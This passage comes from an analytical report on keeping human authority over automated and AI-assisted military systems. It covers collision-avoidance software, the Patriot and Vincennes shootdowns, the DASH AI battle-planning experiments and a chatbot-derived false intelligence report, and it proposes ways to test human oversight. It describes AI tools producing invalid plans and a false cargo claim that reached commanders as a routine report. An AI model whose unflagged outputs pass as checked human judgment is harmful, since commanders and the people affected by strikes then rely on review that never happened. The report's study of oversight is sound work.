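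The late trigger also keeps the system from interfering with the mission. According to Air Combat Command's summary of the design rules, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override it. The override doesn't defeat the system's purpose, because an unconscious pilot won't use it and a conscious one may know that the map is wrong.

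The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. The page is undated, so the total may have risen. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, from July 2021, gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. One of those pilots was a trainee who had lost consciousness when the system recovered his F-16. The Air Force Reserve Command describes his later meeting with the squadron that had tested it. Two men from the same base had died in 2001 in a jet without the system.

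The laboratory helped to develop Auto GCAS, and in some of these cases the pilot might have recovered without it. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without the system, so at least some of the saves are convincing. Testing was also extensive, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, though a count of saves can't confirm that figure.

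Other forces are adopting the idea. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets. Israel's defence ministry signed a contract in December 2026 for a similar system for its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system can also act faster than its crew, but its software has to classify each object by features of its radar track, such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless the operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in ten days, killing three airmen.

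The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading straight for them and launched in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

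The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. That would pass the 37-second test for a single track, but the crew had very little evidence against the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and had an incomplete picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too.

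The inquiry also criticised the classification rules and the training. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew were fully trained, but mainly to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had authority over the launch, but neither their training nor their screen gave them a good reason to hold fire.

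The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down over Iraq on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre explains how the operating mode contributed. After the loss of the Tornado, the unit kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. When an apparent missile came up on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. By Scharre's account, the officer wanted to prepare for a decision, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so the order was in effect a decision to fire.

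The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's wartime performance in a 2005 report. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But the board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

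John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated the human side of the shootdowns for the Army. He had worked on the Patriot early in its development. He argued that the Army had automated the engagement process without thinking enough about what this left for people to do. Crews practised routine drills but did not get enough experience with ambiguous tracks to know when the software might be wrong. Telling them to be more vigilant wouldn't solve this, because people can't stay alert for hours while watching a machine that rarely requires them to act.

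The Army changed the Patriot's software, its procedures and some of its training. But in *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley still considered crews' training and experience inadequate for supervising such an automated system. His findings suggest that switching a weapon from automatic to semi-automatic mode does little by itself. The switch might have saved the F/A-18, but a crew can still approve a mistaken launch, as one did with the Tornado.

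### The USS Vincennes in 1988

People can misjudge an aircraft that the machine has tracked correctly, so the Patriot does not show that people should always overrule the machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner's movements correctly.

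The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards it. The recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. One operator also associated a military code with the airliner, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airport where it had taken off. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, pointed to stress, concentration on the expected attack, and unconscious distortion of the data to fit that expectation.

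About seven minutes passed between the airliner's takeoff and the launch. The captain became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat a little under four minutes before the launch. An operator who needs 37 seconds to review a track could have done so several times in that period. But the time was useful only if someone checked the crew's reports against the data. The displays made this harder than necessary. The large screens didn't show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

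Inagaki lists several modes for Aegis, including a manual mode, a mostly automatic mode in which a person must still press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for defending the ship when the operator has no time to act. The loss of Flight 655 doesn't show that fully automatic fire would have been safer, because correct altitude data don't establish whether an aircraft is hostile, and the result would have depended on the software's engagement rules.

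The system could have made better use of the data by warning the captain, when he was about to fire, that the target was climbing and using a civilian code, and by requiring a second confirmation. Inagaki and Sheridan's stiffened steering wheel similarly resists a dangerous action without making it impossible. An outright block would be riskier because if an attacker imitated an airliner, the block could prevent the crew from defending the ship.

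### Why the two automatic systems fared differently

Auto GCAS and the Patriot both act when a person may be too slow, so time pressure alone can't explain why one has a much better record. They differ in four ways.

| | Auto GCAS | Patriot against a suspected missile |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually; the pilot can override the pull-up and resume the flight | No, once the interceptor hits |
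| How certain is the hazard? | High; the terrain is fixed and mapped | Lower; the software has to infer what a moving object is |
| Who bears the harm from a mistake? | Mainly the pilot whom the system protects | Mainly the people in the other aircraft |
| What produces false alarms? | Errors in position or on the map, or a very late manoeuvre by the pilot | Many friendly aircraft, a few of which resemble missiles |

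Reversibility matters because it lets a person correct the machine afterwards. A needless pull-up may spoil an attack or, in close formation, endanger another aircraft, but usually the pilot only loses a few seconds, so *C* in the takeoff calculation is small compared with *L*. A mistaken Patriot launch can kill a crew, so *C* is very large.

The two systems also have different tasks. Auto GCAS only has to calculate whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground. It doesn't have to determine why the pilot is diving, because almost no reason would justify a crash. The Patriot also has to classify the aircraft it tracks, and it can misclassify one even when it calculates the track accurately. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may give it no evidence beyond that track.

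Consent depends partly on who could be harmed. A fighter pilot can agree before take-off to let software take control, and benefits directly if it works. The Tornado's crew had no say in the Patriot battery's classification rules. But holding fire also puts people at risk. If the target really is a missile, the people it kills may have had no say in the decision either.

The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless objects the system encounters, as it did with overload detectors. Suppose the Patriot's software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, this would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong. Each aircraft may also pass several batteries, which would add chances for error. The Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft. Counting only those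 and the nine missiles, 18% of its targets were friendly. The official figures for Auto GCAS include saves but not needless pull-ups, so we can't directly compare its false-alarm rate with the Patriot's.

Automatic fire can still be the better choice in a heavy missile attack, when many more alerts are real and commanders can clear friendly aircraft from the area. The same battery might therefore need automatic mode one night and semi-automatic mode the next morning. A unit has to plan that change carefully, since the F/A-18 was lost when one crew prepared to fire without accounting for the battery's mode.

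The US Air Force is also developing software to evade missiles automatically. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project directly with Auto GCAS. The American aerospace society AIAA (2026) relays a report that test pilots have used AI on an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile. A needless turn is easier to reverse than a launch, and the pilot who benefits bears most of the risk. But an incoming missile is harder to identify than a mountain, and an abrupt turn could take the jet towards another threat, so the designers can't assume that the software will succeed as Auto GCAS has.

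These differences also help determine the system's default for the second track in the veto example, which the operator has no time to review. If the track could be a friendly aircraft, the system should normally hold fire. If it follows a ballistic path through airspace that commanders have closed to friendly aircraft, the system may be justified in firing, within the legal limits on force. The commander should choose the default before the mission, and the display should show the operator which tracks the system will decide on its own.

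## Making human approval count when software proposes the plan

An operator who has plenty of time can still lose decision authority if an agent prepares the choices. Suppose a commander has to get a company across a river and could use any of forty workable combinations of crossing point, start time and supporting fire. The agent displays five, and the commander studies them and approves the second. This is management by consent, and the log records no handoff, even though the agent ruled out thirty-five plans that the commander never saw.

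A busy commander will probably read the plan at the top of the list most closely. If a new list comes every two minutes and a proper check takes five, the commander has to approve half-read plans or fall behind. If somebody asked the agent only for ways to cross, it may never list staying put as an option. A pre-mission agreement doesn't address these problems if it covers only who does each task, because approving the plan is still the commander's task.

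The Pentagon is already fielding software of this kind. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the software scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options within seconds, while leaving target selection to people. Whether people really select the targets depends on how well they can check options that arrive so fast. A series of US Air Force experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), gives some idea of the problem.

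### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second experiment took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per minute.

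Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks complete. To reject it, a reviewer has to know how the sensor works and what the weather is, and think to connect the two.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), leaves out Claude's warning and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Without that change, about three in ten recommendations were invalid. The release doesn't identify who judged validity, and it gives no accuracy figure for the staff,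 so "on par" could mean that both did well or both did badly. Researchers also collected data on the operators' workload, but the release gives none of the numbers.

### DASH-3: 48% against 97%

The third experiment, in September 2025, gave American, Canadian and British personnel harder problems. They had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took less than a minute and reached 97%. These figures come from an Air Force public affairs article by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

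Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force, which ran the programme, also scored the plans. Henley doesn't mention who scored them, and neither account gives the number of plans scored or indicates whether the evaluators knew which ones came from software.

The 97% also comes from the best tool, and Henley gives no validity scores for the others. A tool can score highest through luck as well as quality. If seven tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a score as high as 97%, but a fair comparison would match the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

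Picking the top scorer also rewards preparation. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told Breaking Defense that the winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, someone would have to do that work before the software could run. The human participants worked under deliberate stress on problems outside their normal training, after reading about 20 pages of new material. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The official article omits these caveats.

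It discloses that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Because the DASH-2 example was a mistake about weather, the 97% may not show whether the software would now account for the cloud.

Even so, people in the experiment forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure, and the best software didn't. The gap might be smaller in practice, but it probably wouldn't disappear, because combat is also stressful and full of unfamiliar problems.

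### Checking takes longer than planning

In DASH-2, the software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while the staff produced one every 5 minutes and 20 seconds. If a reviewer needs one minute to check each plan, the software's ten plans take 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or about one a minute. The software is then about five times as fast as the staff, instead of 400 times. Making it faster would hardly help, since checking already takes almost all the time.

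Human review becomes harder as software proposes more plans. Two of the DASH-2 companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, one reviewer would need about five hours to check the solutions to a single problem.

Suppose a commander has four minutes to choose among ten plans, three of which are unworkable. The commander could read four of them properly, but the agent's ranking would largely determine which four. Dividing the time equally would leave 24 seconds for each plan, which is probably too little to catch an unsuitable sensor. In both cases, the log will record that the agent offered ten plans and an officer approved one.

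The comparison also doesn't measure what the staff learned in the 16 minutes they spent planning. People who write a plan learn where the fuel is short and which assumptions are shaky, and they need that knowledge to check anybody else's plan. If a commander's staff only reviews plans, it may become worse at reviewing them after a year or two.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The second error is harder to guard against because there is nothing on the screen to question. Other people trust the software too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

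### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

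*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice. The analyst first queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence to reach its conclusion. The analyst then had AI write up that conclusion as an ordinary intelligence report. The second use matters more for approval because officers usually trust reports in this familiar format, and nothing in the format showed them that the central claim came from a chatbot.

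CNN's account rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and US Central Command hadn't responded to a request for comment when The Straits Times published the AFP news agency's version, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four sources are fairly good evidence that the military prepared an operation and stopped it, but the claim that the report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one of them.

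CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is also not publicly known whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer or why officials took a second look.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the episode appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. It is one if the analyst trusted the chatbot's answer without checking it. But an analyst who checked the answer carefully against poor records did not show automation bias, and would need better records rather than a warning about trust.

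The episode is also evidence that human review can work. People stopped the operation once they looked at the underlying intelligence instead of the finished report. But aircraft were already in the air by then, and a unit can't count on somebody becoming suspicious in time.

### The school in Minab and the September hearing

On the first day of the same war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150, mostly children. US investigators consider American forces likely responsible, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

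The building had once been part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. People later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old.

AI's role is disputed. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who said that the compound would have come from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Neither account shows that software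 selected the school. It is also unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

Lawmakers focused on whether a human had verified the target, a question that had no official answer when Military Times reported on it. The answer might not reveal much, because a reviewer could have carefully checked the building against the old imagery and confirmed that it was a naval facility. More useful questions would be what evidence the reviewer had, how old it was, and whether it came from a different source than the target entry.

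The strikes covered more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer than that. Albergotti's sources describe reviewers looking over such targets during the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and several teams can work at once. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 14 people could complete by working 12 hours each. The public record doesn't show how many reviewers there were or how long they spent.

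Witnesses discussed the value of human approval more generally at the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, hosted the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the military or the investigators. Their testimony therefore bears more on policy than on what caused the strike in Minab.

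Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The change is sensible whoever chose the target, but reviewing the same database a second time would repeat the database's errors.

### Is human approval only nominal?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without describing what the person does. They want designers to specify what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything. As a military example, Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that, early in the Gaza war, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the Lavender targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

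Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance on decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but helped on creation tasks and where the AI wasn't better. If that holds for military planning, adding a person to a tool like the best one in DASH-3 could make the results worse.

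Human review can make a system less accurate and still be worthwhile. Suppose software produces 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and a reviewer rejects two of the three bad plans but also ten good ones. Accepting every plan would have been correct 97 times, while the reviewer is correct only 89 times. But only one bad plan gets through instead of three, and a commander who needs a single plan still has 87 good ones to choose from. The reviewer is worth having when a bad plan can kill people and wrongly rejecting a good one does little harm.

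The argument for software is that human judgment was never as good as its defenders suggest. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Albergotti argues that software probably wouldn't have made the Minab mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite pictures could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

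We can't know whether software would have caught the error. Software that consulted only the target database would have found a naval facility, as the people did. Software might be better used to point reviewers to doubtful cases than to get their agreement. Some targeting experts want automatic cross-checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing each anomaly.

A cross-check could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the cross-check flags 4 of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would have about 54 flagged targets to examine. At ten minutes each, that would take 9 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. Even if they spent an hour on each flagged target, they would need only 54 hours. But most flags would be false and one wrong target would not be flagged, so the cross-check should supplement the ordinary review,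 not replace it.

Richards and Arrington make a similar distinction for headquarters staff. They would use AI to shrink the part of the staff that produces information, while largely keeping the people who coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a staff cut too far may not withstand a broken network link or the loss of a section chief. It would also have fewer people to check plans.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

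Reviewers can check a plan faster if they can see what it depends on. US military researchers tested this in simplified versions of IMPACT, the play-based system for base defence, and Barnes and colleagues summarise the results.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave each participant 24 scenarios with two plans, A and B. The agent always ranked A first, but alerts that arrived during the scenario supported B in 37% of cases, so a participant who always agreed with the agent would have been right 63% of the time. In a third of the scenarios, the display showed only what the agent planned to do. In another third it added the agent's reasons, and in the rest it also showed the predicted outcome and the uncertainty.

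Participants made better choices as the display showed more information. With the two fuller displays, they accepted fewer wrong plans and also rejected fewer right ones, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious. The extra information didn't slow them down or increase their workload.

The fullest display had combined predictions with information about uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment. The uncertainty information improved decisions beyond what predictions achieved, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's plan when the alternative was correct. But in experiments with a small robot that accompanies infantry, adding it had no clear benefit. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the value of uncertainty information depends on the setting and the format of the display.

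Other experiments suggest that the benefits of transparency have limits. Short written reasons helped RoboLeader's operators avoid relying on it too much, but unnecessary information made them perform worse. The Army aviator study's results on transparency were inconsistent.

Choosing between two plans is also much easier than choosing among ten. The IMPACT agent worked from a limited set of factors, such as fuel and time to target, that participants could compare on a graph. A chatbot, however, can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. An explanation from the analyst's chatbot of why the ship's cargo looked like weapons components might only have made the false report more convincing.

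An explanation is therefore most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer knows what to look up from "Assumes clear sky over the target; forecast three hours old", whereas "97% viable" describes a batch of plans and doesn't help anyone judge the one on the screen. An intelligence report could likewise mark the statements that came from software and link each to the original record.

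### Samples, independent judgments and limits on pace

If a unit still has more plans than it can check, it can protect the quality of its approvals in three main ways. The figures below are illustrative.

Reviewing a sample of plans takes the least time. If three of ten plans are unworkable and a reviewer checks two at random, there is a 53% chance of finding at least one bad plan. If only 3% of plans are bad, the reviewer must check 99 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling can reveal that a tool has started to go wrong, but it can't establish that the plan a commander is about to approve is sound. It suits work that people can correct later, such as sorting photographs. For a strike, somebody has to check the chosen plan in full. Sampling the plans that the agent discarded can still help, because it may reveal a good option that never reached the list.

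**Forcing an independent judgment** means having the operator record an opinion before seeing the agent's. This makes it harder to drift into agreement, but it is slow. The DASH-2 staff needed more than five minutes to write each plan. A faster version has the operator spend a minute listing what would rule a plan out, such as cloud, low fuel or friendly troops nearby, and then check the agent's plans against the list.

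The judgment also has to draw on separate evidence. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad plans for unrelated reasons will both miss only 4%, but if they rely on the same outdated picture, they may miss the same 20%. The second approval then increases confidence without catching any more bad plans. The repeated reviews in Minab seem to have had this weakness. For the Chinese ship, a second analyst would have needed the manifest itself, not just the finished report.

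**Limiting the pace** means the agent may not submit plans faster than people can check them. Without a limit, even a small difference in speed creates a growing backlog. If a plan arrives every 50 seconds and a check takes 60, after an hour 72 plans have arrived and 12 are still waiting. The last of them will wait 12 minutes, and the target may have moved by then. The reviewer will also be tempted to catch up by checking less. A limit of one plan a minute prevents the backlog.

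Limiting how many plans the agent can submit for review causes delay, and the agent may hold back a better plan while the operator studies a worse one. The agent's ranking also gains influence, because it determines which plans the operator sees. An enemy who plans faster may gain an advantage, and no such limit is possible against an incoming missile. In that case, the response has to follow rules that the commander set before the mission. If a commander lifts the limit during a fast-moving operation, the log should record the extra plans as unchecked, because recording them as approved would make an operator answerable for a judgment that nobody had time to make.

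## Testing the arrangement

A pre-mission agreement can give the operator ten seconds to veto a takeover, but the unit has to test whether operators can use that time. The test should start from a specific claim about authority, because a claim like "the system improves performance" is too vague to be proved wrong. For drone A in the bridge mission, the claim could be that an operator who wants to keep the drone can refuse a takeover in time, and can get the drone back after one, in at least 99 of 100 attempts. The unit should write down the claim, the pass mark and the conditions before the first trial, because people are tempted to lower the mark after a disappointing result.

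O'Hara and Higgins describe organising this evidence into a safety case. Designers write out the argument that the system is safe, then collect evidence for each step. They check the requirements first, then try simple prototypes, and finally run realistic scenarios in a detailed simulator.

### Yoked controls

O'Hara and Higgins found that some studies of adaptive automation couldn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of helping. The 2009 test of a performance trigger by Parasuraman and colleagues had this problem. Suppose RoboLeader takes over routing whenever a convoy operator seems overloaded, for a total of six minutes in a 20-minute mission. If operators do better than with manual control, six minutes of help at any time might have done as much good. If they do better than with static automation, they may have benefited from doing the routing themselves for the other 14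 minutes.

In a yoked control, each operator in the control group gets the same sequence of takeovers and returns as a partner in the adaptive group. If the adaptive group still does better, then fitting the timing to each operator mattered.

*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reports the EEG experiment described earlier, which used this design and added a third group with a random schedule and a similar number of switches. Average tracking error was 8.55 in the adaptive group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. Workload ratings were 63.7, 88.0 and 88.5, respectively.

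In half the sessions, the researchers reversed the trigger, so the software automated the task when the person's engagement was low and returned it when engagement was high. The adaptive group's advantage came from the sessions with the normal trigger. But that trigger switched control about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds, which would be intolerable for someone commanding a convoy.

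A yoked control can also fail when both partners face attacks at the same time. If every mission has a drone attack in the seventh minute, the adaptive operator gets help then, and so does the yoked partner, whose help is well timed only by coincidence. The attacks should come at different times for the two partners. The test also still needs a manual condition, because badly timed takeovers may leave the yoked group worse off than people with no help. All groups need equal preparation, which the people and software in DASH-3 did not have.

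### The STAR-SKY pilot study

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a new air force testbed that shows why these controls matter. Researchers from Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the simulator. A participant flies a Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missile sites and forbidden airspace.

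In the pilot study, participants flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an agent that recommended taking over the aircraft's altitude and heading. They could accept or reject each recommendation. Without help, performance averaged 64%, participants missed 33% of their strikes, and workload averaged 14.4 on a 20-point scale. The corresponding figures were 81%, 12.5% and 13.4 with the autopilot, and 89%, 8% and 12.6 with the agent.

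These results are promising but don't show that the agent's timing helped. The agent could also fly the aircraft to its next objective, so it may have been more useful than the autopilot no matter when it came on, and the study had no yoked group to separate the effect of timing from that of the extra ability. Paul and colleagues list the sessions as no help, autopilot, agent, and then the same three again. If participants flew them in that order, they had more practice when they got the agent than in the other two sessions of each set.

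The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any test of statistical significance. Most of its averages are close to multiples of one eighth, which would fit eight flights per mode, perhaps by four people flying each mode twice. If each flight had three targets, as on the paper's sample map, the participants would have missed 8, 3 and 2 of 24 strikes, and the agent's advantage over the autopilot would be one strike.

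The study also left out the hardest question about authority. Paul and colleagues say the system may let AI take direct control when there is too little time for a human decision, but in the pilot study the agent always needed the participant's consent.

### Varying the load and injecting failures

A test needs quiet, busy and overloaded periods because false alarms and missed calls for help appear under different loads. The overloaded periods should be hard enough that operators without help start to fail.

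Researchers can easily set the task load too low. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, a US Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, Rowan (2023) had people do much the same four tasks as the Army aviators. In the busier condition, participants got four times as many radio calls and ten times as many pump failures. They still rated their workload at only 49% of their maximum on average, against 39% in the easier condition. The study is therefore weak evidence about overload.

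Testers should also make the system fail on purpose. They could have the agent recommend a route through a minefield, take over from an operator who is coping, or fail to take over when it should. They could also cut the radio link halfway through a handoff, or have two vehicles need help at once. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues built failures into their experiments in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Participants had to notice when an automated system failed to correct a fault, and the system was more reliable for some participants than for others.

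If the agent fails in every third trial, operators will expect failures and watch closely. In service, a rare failure comes after weeks of reliable operation. Some operators should therefore have a long run without failures before the first one, and the testers should report separately how they respond to that failure. Each operator can be surprised only once, so the test needs many operators.

### The cost of a handoff

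Rowan mainly wanted to know whether switching automation on or off adds to workload. He first modelled the four tasks in IMPRINT, a US Army program that scores how much each task demands of a person's eyes, ears, hands and thinking. The model predicted that workload in the busier condition would fall from about 42 to 23 as soon as software took over the tracking task.

He then ran three studies with 40 people each. The first compared easy and busy periods, and the second compared manual and automatic tracking. In the third, nearly all the participants were military officers. Each worked for 20 minutes without a break, and tracking switched between manual and automatic at 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Because the switches came at fixed times, the study tested how much switching disrupted people's work, not whether the help came at the right time.

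Automatic tracking reduced workload overall. Participants' ratings averaged 37% of their maximum, compared with 51% for manual tracking. But their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it. Over 60 seconds the difference was no longer significant. Rowan concludes that a switch can increase workload for up to 30 seconds, even when it brings help.

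Fifteen of the 40 participants in the third study did not immediately notice when automatic tracking started, although the system gave six cues, including a tone. Rowan found no change in performance around the switches, but the software averaged performance over five-second periods, which could have hidden a brief lapse.

The pupil data are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. The 30-second average includes the first five seconds, so a short reaction to the tone could account for part of the difference. The ratings Rowan reports near the switches compare manual with automatic tracking rather than the periods before and after a switch, so they don't confirm a rise. For the third study as a whole, Rowan's summary table shows smaller left pupils in the easier condition, but his text gives averages of 3.45 millimetres for that condition and 3.40 for the busier one.

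Rowan revised his model by adding a 30-second transition task with a demand of 7.6. Manual tracking has a demand of 11.3 and automatic tracking 1.7. With the transition task added to automatic tracking, an operator who hands over tracking would get only about a fifth of the full reduction in demand during the first 30 seconds, ignoring interference between tasks. Rowan took the 7.6 from standard values in IMPRINT and did not test the revised model on new participants. Still, testers should score the 30 seconds after each handoff separately.

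### What each measure misses

No single score can establish that an arrangement works, since each can look good while something important goes wrong.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Whether the operator succeeded through luck or was close to losing control |
| Time to regain control | Whether the operator understood the situation; a fast response can be a turn the wrong way |
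| Wrong approvals, from planted bad proposals | Good proposals that a suspicious operator rejects |
| Missed vetoes, from planted bad actions | Why the operator missed them: no time, no evidence or no attention |
| Unwanted takeovers | Occasions when the operator needed help and none came |
| Situation awareness probes, which pause the mission for questions | What the operator would have noticed without the question; the pause also gives a rest |
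| Workload ratings | Short peaks; ratings after a mission may mostly reflect its last few minutes |

Rowan saw the problem with workload ratings in his third study, where people who finished with a busy period rated the whole session as harder.

The measures are more useful together. If missions succeed but operators miss half the planted vetoes, the agent is probably making the decisions and happens to be right. If operators regain control quickly but answer the situation questions badly, they need a better briefing at the handoff.

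### Why averages hide rare failures

O'Hara and Higgins quote advice from the nuclear industry to judge the lowest scores as well as the average ones. Suppose that with one system the operator regains control in 3.5 seconds in 99 of 100 handoffs and in 60 seconds in the other, an average of 4.1 seconds. With a second system, every handoff takes 5 seconds. The first has the better average, but during its 60-second handoff a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 900 metres, almost the full width of the bridge mission's corridor.

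A test may also be too short to include the bad handoff at all. If *p* is the chance of failure in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

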